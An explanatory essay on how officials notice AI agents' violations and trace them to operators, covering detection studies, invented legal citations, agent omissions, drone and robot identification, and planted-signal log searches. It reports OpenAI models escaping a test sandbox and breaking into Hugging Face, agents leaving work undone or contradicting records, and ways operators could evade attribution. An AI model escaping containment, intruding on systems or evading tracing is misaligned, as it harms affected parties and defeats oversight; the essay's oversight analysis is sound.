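Overworked officials also have to decide when to make an effort. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats this as a problem of spending a limited budget over time. In its example, a caseworker places homeless households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more stability. The default rule gives transitional housing to the neediest household. If the caseworker sees that another household would gain more from it, they can override the rule, but only a fixed number of times.

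An override used today is not available tomorrow. Suppose the caseworker has τ periods and k overrides left, and let V be the total benefit the caseworker can expect from a given position. If an override now would bring a gain of Δ, the caseworker should use it only when

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of keeping one more override for later. In the simplest case, there are two periods and one override. Suppose the default is right half the time, and an override gains 10 units on average when the default is wrong. Saving the override for the last period is then worth 5 units, so the caseworker should use it in the first period only for a gain of at least 5.

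If every gain were ten times larger, the cut-off would rise from 5 to 50 and the caseworker would override as often as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides, under certain assumptions about how gains vary. The shape of that variation does affect the timing. The caseworker should wait for the most important cases if a few matter far more than the rest, but use overrides more steadily if most cases offer similar gains, because waiting then brings little benefit.

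The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm to override, so the researchers used a short decision tree to work out the usual pattern of placements and counted any departure from it as an override. Compared with Tuesday to Friday, the odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays and 24% lower at weekends. The odds were highest around October, when the federal fiscal year begins. They were 41% lower in December and 29% lower in June than in October.

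Pokharel and colleagues describe their calendar results as descriptive only, and don't conclude that caseworkers start each week and year with a fresh supply of discretion and gradually use it up. The weekly pattern could have other causes, since fewer staff work at weekends and a household that has waited until Monday may be in a worse state and need an unusual placement. The model gives only weak support for the idea that caseworkers use more discretion early. In one set of two-period examples, the caseworker overrode slightly more often in the first period, and only when households' possible improvements were almost identical.

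The results on capacity fit the theory better. Caseworkers were less likely to move a household down from transitional housing to a shelter when more people had left transitional housing in the previous week. Officials seem to use their judgment more freely when they have more capacity to spare. Unlike a housing place, though, a police officer's spare time can't be saved for a busier day. This suggests that officers will record more violations by AI agents on quiet shifts, whatever the day of the week.

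### Predictions for AI agents

If these theories are right, officials will tend to ignore an AI agent's violation when they have no form for it. This could be tested in California, where officers had no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation until July 2026 but could always leave a parking ticket. If recorded moving violations jumped after that date without a similar change in parking tickets, and the cars' driving had not changed, that would suggest that having a form made the difference.

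Officials are also likely to do less when there is nobody to question. A fair test would compare how often officers act when a human driver and an empty robotaxi make the same illegal turn at the same junction. The San Bruno officers did pull over an empty Waymo, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because their job that night was to look for bad driving and stop cars.

A third prediction is that officials will lose interest if they never see a result. A parking officer knows that a ticket leads to a fine, whereas an officer who reports a robotaxi may hear nothing back, particularly if the regulator is short of staff. A police department could randomly choose half of its officers to hear what happened to their reports, then count how many reports each group sends over the following months. This would cost little and would test the prediction better than another survey of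 officers' attitudes.

Officials are probably much quicker to act when an agent gets in the way of their own work. A robotaxi that blocks a fire station's exit will get attention at once, while one that speeds past probably won't. A clerk will return a filing that lacks a case number, because the system won't accept it, but may enter a neat motion full of invented precedents without checking them. If so, official records will overrepresent obstructions and underrepresent violations that endanger or mislead other people. Comparing the records with a random sample of street video, or of fully checked court filings, would show how large the distortion is.

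### Filtering out trivial cases

One could reasonably argue that none of this matters much, because discretion is a useful filter. Officials ignore most small offences by humans too, and a regulator who received a report of every robotaxi that waited a few seconds too long would struggle to find the serious cases. Evidence from Gujarat supports this up to a point, since officials there achieved more by concentrating on the worst polluters.

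Overlooking minor violations works less well for software that runs in many places at once. One car that edges over a stop line is trivial, but a thousand cars doing it every day may be dangerous. An officer who sees only one of them can judge how serious the incident looks but usually not how common it is. Ignoring a human driver's small violation loses little information because the next driver is a different person, but ignoring the same violation in a fleet can hide a fault that the developer could have fixed for every car.

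Officials also use their discretion unevenly. If two trained inspectors in the same kitchen disagree more often than not, two police departments with different priorities will probably disagree even more. Uneven attention can produce evidence that seems to justify it. Lipsky describes how police who watch Black teenagers more closely arrest more of them, and then treat the arrests as proof that the suspicion was right. A company with conspicuous cars could similarly collect more notices than one whose cars blend into traffic, and look worse than it is. The risk to people is greater in public offices. Clerks who associate AI with applicants who can't afford a lawyer may check those applicants' papers more strictly than they would check the same work from a law firm.

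Removing all discretion would be a poor answer because, as Goldsmith and Yang point out, rigid policies such as mandatory arrest make officials more predictable even when the result is harmful. A more limited approach would be to require officials to record a short list of serious events. King County's inspectors were more likely to agree about critical violations than about lesser ones, which suggests that these records could be fairly consistent. For example, officers might have to report every driverless car that delays an ambulance but could decide for themselves whether to report a clumsy U-turn on an empty road.

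## Noticing that an agent has broken a rule

Officials have discretion only over conduct they notice. To notice that an AI agent has broken a rule, an official must see the conduct, recognise that an agent was behind it, and recognise that it breaks a rule. An official can manage one of these and fail at another. For example, a police officer may see a car stop and know that it is driverless without knowing that stopping there is illegal. A clerk may spot a false statement without realising that software wrote it.

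### Four kinds of encounter

The main difficulty with a robotaxi is seeing the violation. The roof sensors and empty driver's seat show that an AI is driving, and running a red light looks the same whoever is driving. But an officer has to see the violation happen, or a camera like those on Austin's school buses has to record it. It is harder to tell whether a rule has been broken when the answer depends on something out of view, such as whether the company's permit covers that road.

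A court filing always reaches a clerk, even if nobody there reads it closely. It is hard to tell what part AI played in the filing, and how hard it is to spot the violation depends on the type of error. Hicks explains that anyone can use a free online search to find out that a cited case doesn't exist, but it takes careful reading to discover that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for.

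A call taker hears a call once and usually has no document to go back to. Modern artificial voices are hard to recognise, and recognising one wouldn't by itself show that an agent had broken a rule, because an agent might properly phone a benefits office for somebody who is ill. To identify a violation, the call taker would have to know that the agent was lying or had no authority to act for that person.

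Misbehaving agents are probably hardest to notice in benefit claims. A name, a date of birth and an income look the same on a form whether a person or an AI agent entered them, and a caseworker can only see that an income is false by comparing it with a payroll record. If an agent submitted 400 false claims to a large agency, 40 caseworkers might each receive ten of them among hundreds of others and notice nothing unusual.

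An official can sometimes act without knowing whether AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a criminal appeal, decided on 4 December 2026, in which Nebraska's Supreme Court found two citations of nonexistent cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not need to establish where the citations came from, and never did, because lawyers must check their citations however they produce them.

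The origin of an invented citation matters more to people who want to correct the software or count its failures. One public tracker of AI incidents listed generative AI as the system involved in the Nebraska case, although the court had made no such finding. Officials would make the same mistake if they reported every invented citation as an AI error.

### Recognising AI-written text

Most people can barely tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by people or by AI systems posing as people. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study the paper cites, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%.

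Knowing a type of document well doesn't seem to help people much in spotting AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on this, includes one in which eight spine surgery specialists could not tell which personal statements for applications to their own field had been written by AI. In another, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. A benefits officer who has read thousands of hardship letters may therefore be no better than anyone else at spotting the ones AI wrote.

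Experience with AI is much more useful. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to read non-fiction articles in batches of 60. Half came from publications such as the New York Times, and AI models had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. In the first batch, four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. Their accuracy was close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

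Five readers who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles in that batch and mistook about 4% of the human articles for AI. Across all five batches, their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The vote stayed accurate even when the researchers told a model to avoid the signs these readers looked for, such as overused words and quotations that all sounded alike.

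A court could not expect a single clerk to do as well. One of the five readers took slang and contractions as evidence of a human author and caught none of the AI articles in the last batch. The readers also had time to write a paragraph explaining each decision. Still, an agency that needs somebody to look at suspicious documents should probably choose staff who use chatbots, since doing so costs nothing.

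Officials may become less accurate over long sessions. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news, and after about 30 items their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake". The average participant judged only two or three items, so the fatigue result must come from the few who judged many more. But a clerk with a full queue would review 30 documents within a few days.

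### What newer models have changed

Text from newer models is somewhat harder to identify, but software has become much better at identifying it. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared three generations of models as writers and detectors. The oldest detectors were correct about 52% of the time. The newest were correct about 95% of the time on text from the two older generations and 91.5% on text from their own.

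The strongest results come from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which gave current models a document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents by people. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o was only 55% accurate in 2024, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now reaches 94%. Checking a thousand documents with one of the leading models costs about $27, though the documents averaged only 751 words and many court filings are far longer.

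These are tests of machines, and it is unclear whether people have kept up with newer models. The skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' 2025 study judged text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which are all now about two years old or more. Those readers use such systems constantly, so they might do as well with today's models, but the study doesn't show that.

Court filings also differ from the essays, news stories, fiction and peer reviews in Desai and colleagues' collection. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases, so it is harder to tell one author from another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. To find sensible settings, the Stanford researchers took as examples of AI writing those filings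 in which judges had found invented material. They then estimated that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined showed signs of AI drafting.

Shah and Levy's detector raised almost no false alarms on older federal documents, but that test doesn't measure how many AI-written complaints it misses. Documents that people and AI wrote together are even harder to detect. When a model had written or polished text based on a person's own ideas, the leading systems that Desai and colleagues tested detected AI's involvement in only about 77% to 81% of cases.

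Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of limited use to a clerk, because using AI to draft a complaint doesn't generally break a rule. A court that flagged every AI-written complaint would flag perhaps a third of all complaints, and most of those might be proper. Detectors are more useful for research on how AI is spreading than for deciding which filings need attention.

### Voices on the telephone

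People can recognise artificial voices better than artificial text, but not well enough to rely on. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people listened to short recordings and decided whether each was real. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021. They identified 61.3% of those made with the commercial voice systems that a caller could most easily buy.

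The larger change was in how people judged real voices. Listeners accepted 72.7% of genuine recordings in 2021, but only 64.1% in the new study. Müller and Choong conclude that people are increasingly suspicious of everyone. This is worrying for emergency dispatchers, who at the new study's rate would doubt more than one in three genuine callers.

Players of the game could replay a clip as often as they liked, whereas a call taker hears the voice once, over a telephone line. But a call taker can ask questions and listen to the answers, which players could not do. Players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, probably because they learned after each round whether they were right. Staff on public telephone lines seldom get that kind of feedback.

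Listeners did worse in a much smaller experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). The 22 participants heard 16 short scam-style messages and correctly judged whether the speaker was human or artificial only 37.5% of the time. They relied on pauses, filler words and signs of emotion, but the scripts for both kinds of speaker included the same hesitations. The experiment used only two voices of each kind, so the result may depend a good deal on the particular voices.

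Recognising a familiar voice offers little protection either. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites research in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker about 80% of the time. To confirm who is calling, an official would do better to ring back on a number already on file than to listen for something odd in the voice.

### Rare violations and false flags

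The reading and listening experiments probably overstate how well people would do in the field, because about half of the material in the main ones was artificial and participants knew that they were looking for it. Filings that break a rule are presumably much rarer. Psychologists have found a low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for rare targets miss a larger share of them than people searching for common ones, even when each target is equally easy to see.

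The effect is best known from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Someone who has found nothing in several hundred bags tends to stop searching each bag sooner and to want stronger evidence before calling anything a weapon. It is uncertain how strong the effect would be among clerks, because reading a motion is different from scanning an image, but they also work through long queues in which nearly everything is innocent.

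Rarity also makes a clerk's suspicions less reliable. Take an invented example in which a court receives 10,000 filings and 200 of them break a rule. A clerk flags 80% of the filings that break a rule and 5% of those that don't, which sounds like good work. The clerk has then correctly flagged 160 filings and missed 40. But 5% of the other 9,800 is 490, so the share of flags that are right is

160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 0.25.

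About three flags in four fall on somebody who has done nothing wrong.

Catching more violations would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the clerk caught all 200, only 29% of the flags would be right. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% of proper filings would raise the share to 62% without catching any more violations, because proper filings far outnumber violations. If the low-prevalence effect led the clerk to catch only half of the violations, while flagging as many proper filings as before, one flag in six would be right.

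Each false flag harms the applicant. A court may demand an explanation from a person who has no lawyer to write it, or postpone a hearing about their home. In a benefits office, a flag can delay money the applicant needs for rent. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists ruined credit, lost independence and worsened health among the harms that faulty automated systems have caused to people on benefits. Those harms came from software, but a clerk who stops a payment by mistake can cause the same ones.

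The burden may also fall unevenly. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which criticises Shah and Levy's use of a detector, cites research in which detectors were more likely to flag the work of non-native English speakers. Newer detectors may be fairer, but the low error rates that Desai and colleagues report don't show how accurate those detectors would be on a complaint written by a tenant with limited English. Georgetown Law sensibly treats a detector's result as limited evidence that doesn't settle the question.

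False flags also take up officials' time. If each one in the invented example took ten minutes to clear, the clerk would spend about 82 hours on honest people's filings. A clerk who finds that most flags are false may reasonably stop raising them.

### Invented citations in court

Invented citations are the best-documented error by AI systems in clerical work, largely because the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the database that Hicks cites. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026. Eleven months earlier it was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

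New cases have nevertheless become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the fourth when Robert's article appeared on 23 November, but that figure will rise because the quarter had more than five weeks left and decisions take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

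The decline is good news about invented cases, but it could also mean the remaining errors are harder to notice. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. The cases in such a brief are real, so it would pass a check for invented ones. Some of these errors break no rule and hurt only the person who filed the brief, and only a lawyer who knows the case can see them.

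Courts could use software, rather than clerks, to detect invented cases. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it cannot find. A court could run it on each filing as it arrives. Someone would still have to check the flags, because a flagged citation may only contain a typing error or refer to a real decision that the collection lacks. But checking whether a case exists takes minutes and gives a definite answer, unlike judging whether a paragraph sounds artificial.

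### Fake students and real thieves

California's community colleges admit almost anyone who applies, which lets thieves enrol under stolen or invented identities, stay long enough to collect financial aid, and disappear. College staff call these applicants ghost students. An admissions clerk sees a plausible application from one person, and a teacher may see only a name on the register of an online course.

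The current figures for this kind of fraud come from a federal investigation and don't show how much of it affected California's colleges. In October 2026, federal officials charged five people over an international scheme and said they had uncovered more than 830,000 fake student accounts, according to KFBK News Radio's *DOJ’s ‘Operation Ghostbusters’ Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026). Investigators estimated that fraudsters had stolen about $200 million, as The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers* (2026) reported. If both figures describe the same scheme, the average is only about $240 per account, which suggests that many accounts never produced any money.

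Money Talks News' *'Operation Ghostbusters'* (2026) describes human fraud using stolen identities and applications that AI had filled in. The software presumably did what its users wanted. By contrast, most people who file an invented legal citation probably believe that the case exists, so the mistake is the AI system's, although they should have checked it. Officials who record both as "AI misconduct" would send developers reports of faults that don't exist, and might treat careless litigants as criminals.

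An AI error is often easy to spot because nobody has tried to hide it. A citation of a nonexistent case, for example, will fail every search. But a thief who has bought a real person's name and date of birth can use them to pass an identity check. Officials are more likely to find evidence of the theft in a pattern across applications, such as hundreds of students sharing a bank account or telephone number. Only someone with access to all the records can see that pattern, so training each clerk to examine single applications more closely would probably catch few thieves and delay many real students.

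### Work that nobody did

Omissions are the hardest violations to notice because they leave nothing to look at. A caseworker can catch a wrong figure by reading the letter that contains it. But if an agency's agent reads a claimant's message about a lost job and never updates the claim, the file looks the same as it did the day before. To notice the violation, the caseworker has to know what should have happened and by when.

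Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, studied what agents do when public-service staff give them vague instructions. They built four simulated workplaces: a city allocating money to residents' proposals, a hospital planning its wards, a college assembling its course catalogue and a local authority monitoring its waterways. Each was a folder of records with unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision or gaps in the data. Ten AI models worked in these folders for 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. In three-quarters of the runs the prompt was open-ended, such as "Do what you want", and in the rest it was a request for a short summary of the files.

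The agents read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, which a supervisor could find in the log. In just over half, it wrote no file and did not say it needed an instruction. An activity log might not reveal this problem, because an agent that rereads the same files for 50 steps looks busy.

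When the prompt asked for a summary, the agents produced something in 86% of runs but read the main records in only half. Failing to read the records is also an omission, and perhaps a more dangerous one, because the supervisor receives a finished document and has little reason to ask whether the agent read them.

An agent that does nothing when told "Do what you want" has hardly failed, let alone broken a rule. Another 600 runs used a more realistic request to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the ten models behaved much as before. Their reasoning mentioned at least one piece of unfinished business in 59% of runs, but they worked on one in only 3.1%. The agents also could not send a question to a person, so the study counts as inaction some runs in which a real agent might have asked for help.

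The models are a more serious limitation. Most were old or small by the end of 2026, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Current agents might leave much less undone. The tenth model in the extra runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more capable than most of the others and worked on unfinished business in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. This is only one model, but its results suggest that as agents improve, staff may have fewer omissions to find and more confidently worded documents to check.

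The researchers' university had to choose between these kinds of failure when it selected a model to advise applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, which wrote very little in the tests but never contradicted the records, and which tended to state that it needed an instruction when it had no task. That seems a reasonable choice as long as somebody sees those statements. Kozachek and Srivastava point out that when an agent writes nothing, staff have to notice that nothing was done.

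An agency can detect its own agents' omissions by comparing what they have completed with a separate list of what is due. Officials outside the agency have no such list for other people's agents. If a tenant's agent fails to answer an eviction claim, the clerk has no filing to question, and the tenant may first learn of the failure when the court rules for the landlord.

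## Tracing an agent to whoever is responsible

An official who notices a violation may not know whom to contact about it. Attribution links the conduct to a particular agent, such as one car in a fleet of a thousand, and then to the agent's operator and developer. It can also identify the software version or the session involved. A session is a single run of an agent as it appears in a company's records.

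Few remedies require tracing every link. To clear a stalled robotaxi from a junction, an officer only needs to identify the car and have a working telephone number. To impose a fine, an authority has to identify the operator, or whoever else the law holds responsible. Engineers fixing the software need to know the version, because they usually have to reproduce a fault before they can correct it. To stop an agent that submits a hundred applications an hour, the company hosting its AI model needs to identify the session or the account, and can suspend either without knowing who is behind it. A caseworker who only has to correct a wrong entry in a benefits file doesn't need to trace any of these links.

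Software versions are hard to see from outside, but the date of an incident can often identify the version involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model kept its name, so OpenAI could not have told from an undated complaint about "GPT-4o" which version to examine.

### Number plates and robot labels

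Some American states require delivery robots to display identification, much as cars display number plates. The Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2019), a chapter of state law, requires each robot to show its own number, the operating company's name and contact details, and the name and postal address of a representative in the state. Courts handle a robot's traffic violations like parking tickets. The notice must go by post to the representative within 14 days, and the fine cannot exceed those for other local parking offences.

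Officers need to copy the label down, because tracing a robot through state records is slow. Each company gives the state's licensing department a form listing its robots, but the Association of Washington Cities (2019) warned its members that the forms contain personal information and that cities would have to make a public disclosure request to see them.

The West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* require a similar plate. They also forbid robots from interfering unreasonably with pedestrians, so a robot that blocks a kerb ramp there could be breaking the rules.

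An officer has to be close to a robot to read its label. If a robot knocks somebody down and drives on, a witness may remember only a colour and a logo. The company can probably identify the robot from the time and place, since it presumably records where its robots go. But the police then have to trust the company to name the right robot, which they could have identified themselves if someone had read the label.

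### Looking up a drone

Nobody on the ground can read a label on a drone in flight, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally requires drones to broadcast a radio signal called Remote ID, which it describes as a digital licence plate. Nearby receivers can pick up an identifying number, the drone's position and speed, and the location of either its controller or its take-off point. The rule covers both hand-flown and self-flying drones. The number leads to a registered owner but doesn't show whether a person or software was steering.

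The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether police could use these broadcasts. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the tribal, state and local forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. One force thought the signal could help but did not know how to use it. A large city force had expected direct access to owners' records but found that it had none.

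Officers instead had to ask one of 25 FAA liaison agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug and aviation smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said this would significantly delay their response. GAO did not interview a representative sample, so we can't tell from its findings how many American forces had the same difficulty. In an earlier GAO review, nine of 11 law enforcement bodies said that officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA, even though FAA inspectors considered police reports their most useful source.

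The FAA has since built a lookup tool called DiSCVR. An officer enters a drone's serial or registration number, and the tool returns the owner's details and any flight permissions on record. Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* describes how campus police used it to identify the operator of a suspicious drone over a university, phone him at home and confirm that he had permission for a mapping flight. The FAA considers quickly identifying lawful flights the tool's main benefit, because it leaves police more time for the others.

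Most officers still cannot use DiSCVR directly. According to the FAA, most forces send their questions through its liaison agents or partners of the Department of Homeland Security, and direct access requires an application and a federal sponsor. The tool doesn't receive Remote ID signals, so somebody at the scene needs equipment to receive them. A search that finds nothing isn't evidence of a violation, because some drones don't have to be registered.

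In 2026 GAO marked its recommendation on helping local police as implemented, after the FAA supplied slides from a briefing at a public safety conference that March. The slides show that the FAA now has material to teach, but they are weak evidence that patrol officers have learned it. In March 2024 the FAA stopped excusing drone operators who had no Remote ID, but it did not show GAO a working interface for looking up drones' owners until January 2026. For nearly two years, most police officers could not look up for themselves the number that the law required drones to carry.

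### Software agents leave evidence in two places

Software agents have no equivalent of a number plate that officials can use to look up the owner. If an agent sends false applications to a licensing office, the office may have a name, an email address and the network address of the computer that connected to its website. None of these necessarily shows which company hosts the AI model or who is paying for it.

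*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the missing evidence often exists, but someone else holds it. Most capable agents rely on a model that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own computers. The host's logs link every request to a customer's account, but the host doesn't see what the agent then does in the world. In one of the paper's examples, a badly configured agent that monitors prices overwhelms another company's servers. The overwhelmed company sees a flood of traffic and the host sees one session among many, but neither can match the two.

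Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers leave the same gap, which investigators can already close in individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. They worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them one at a time. The problem is arguably worse for public offices, because hardly anyone would open an investigation across several companies over a single false permit application.

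### How two companies found they had the same case

The best-documented example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged an intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. But Hugging Face didn't know which model powered the system, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download and run.

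Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeing the same events from the inside without realising it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a security tool detected suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run.

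On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the test, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, in files they had preserved from an account at a third company where the agents had been storing material. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI warned Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol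 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

An organisation can defend itself before it knows who is responsible for an intrusion, as Hugging Face did when it closed the security hole and rebuilt the affected machines. But only OpenAI, which had developed the agents and was running them, could switch them off. OpenAI could also use its records to tell the two models' actions apart, which an outsider would have found very difficult. It found that the unreleased model was behind most of the intrusion, and that one agent running GPT-5.6 had read ten protected rows of a dataset.

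The case also shows that a visible identity can mislead. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. An investigator who relied only on the account names could have accused people whose credentials had leaked. A benefits officer faces the same risk when a false claim arrives under a real person's name.

Attribution took a week from the end of the break-in, which is quick for a complicated intrusion. But both companies had security staff and detailed logs, and OpenAI came forward. A county licensing office dealing with a misbehaving agent would probably have no security specialists to reconstruct events, and the agent's operator might not know that anything was wrong.

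### Planting a signal and searching the logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make this kind of connection deliberately. Suppose a licensing office receives a stream of false applications and reports them to a body with authority to investigate, such as the police. The investigators work out what the agent reads, perhaps the office's email replies, and put a distinctive signal into one of them. In the simplest version the signal is a made-up reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19.

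The investigators note when the agent reads the reply. They send the code and a narrow period around that time to each participating host, which searches the sessions active then. If the agent passed the reply to its model, the code will be in the log beside the customer's account. The host runs the search inside its own systems, so the investigators don't see other customers' conversations. The host can then warn the customer, suspend the account or give the investigators the customer's details through the proper legal process.

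Some agents don't accept messages, so investigators have to guess where the agent will go next. If it is working through a list of a city's departments, they could plant a code on the next department's web page and set up an alert that goes off when something reads it. If they guess wrong, the agent never sees the code and they learn nothing.

Public offices may already be sending usable signals unintentionally. Chocron and colleagues include case numbers among the suitable codes, and many offices put one in every reply. An office that keeps the exact text of its automatic replies and records when it sent them might therefore be able to request a search after an incident, without having set a trap.

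A code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. An operator who wants to hide can have other software rewrite everything the agent receives, and even an honest operator's software may shorten a page or transcribe a phone call incorrectly. For these cases, the researchers use features of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. Any one feature will appear in many innocent conversations, so the investigators secretly choose several, and the host looks for sessions that contain most of them.

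In the experiment on conversations there were 30 possible features. Choosing five of them gives

30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506

possible combinations. The host counted a match when it found at least three of the five. An operator who knew the whole list but not the selection would have to remove 28 of the 30 features to be certain of escaping. The researchers choose features that the agent needs for its work, so removing them all should make the agent much less useful.

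### How well the search works

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code they put into a conversation and every one that a website's response carried through to the model. Where a code was placed on a web page mattered, because ordinary software often strips out the page's hidden parts. Filtering out anything that resembled a code was possible, but it made the agent less capable. One agent solved 46% of a set of hacking exercises without a filter, 27% with a general filter, and 9% with a filter designed to find planted codes.

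Results for subtler signals depended on the setting and on how much the operator knew. The table gives figures from Chocron and colleagues for five planted features. The third column shows results when software reworded everything the agent received. The fourth shows results when the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared.

| What the agent was reading | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Innocent sessions wrongly matched |
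|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the search in conversations, which are short and may show each feature only once. But with nine planted features instead of five, the host found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also doubled the length of messages and dropped more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer's agent that drops names and numbers will probably not be very persuasive. An operator could also refuse to read anything that might contain a signal, but in the strictest tests this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages.

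False matches are a more serious problem for officials. Suppose a host runs 10,000 sessions during the period in question. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search would return about 150 innocent sessions, probably along with the right one. A stricter setting lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent sessions, but finds the right one only 79% of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for somebody to review.

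Repeating the search with new features should shorten the list. If the errors in the two searches were unrelated, a second search with a 1.5% false-positive rate would leave two or three of the 150 innocent sessions. But the errors may well be related, because a customer whose messages contained the planted features by chance once could easily write the same way again. An exact code would be much safer evidence for serious action, such as cutting off a customer's account.

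All these figures come from laboratory tests. The conversations were synthetic, and no commercial host searched its customers' logs. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions. In the hacking and web-page experiments, the marked material was longer than the unmarked, which may have made the signals easier to find.

The method also depends on the host's cooperation, since the host has to keep logs that identify accounts, search them honestly and not warn the customer. Investigators must be able to place content where the agent will read it and know roughly when it did. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may be in a false name or belong to someone whose password was stolen.

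The largest gap is agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. No outside host has logs of these agents, so Chocron and colleagues exclude them. Hugging Face showed that this arrangement is now practical when it ran a freely available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines after commercial models refused to analyse the attack data. If a search finds nothing, investigators cannot tell whether the agent used a private model, the signal never reached a host's logs, or the host missed it. The method would have identified OpenAI's agents only if OpenAI had searched the records of its own internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

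### Should agents identify themselves all the time?

Agents could instead carry a permanent identifier, as cars do. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft internet standard for this. The company providing an agent uses a secret digital key to sign the requests the agent sends to websites. Each request also includes a web address where the company publishes a matching public key. A website can use the public key to check the signature, then recognise or block the same company's agents on later visits.

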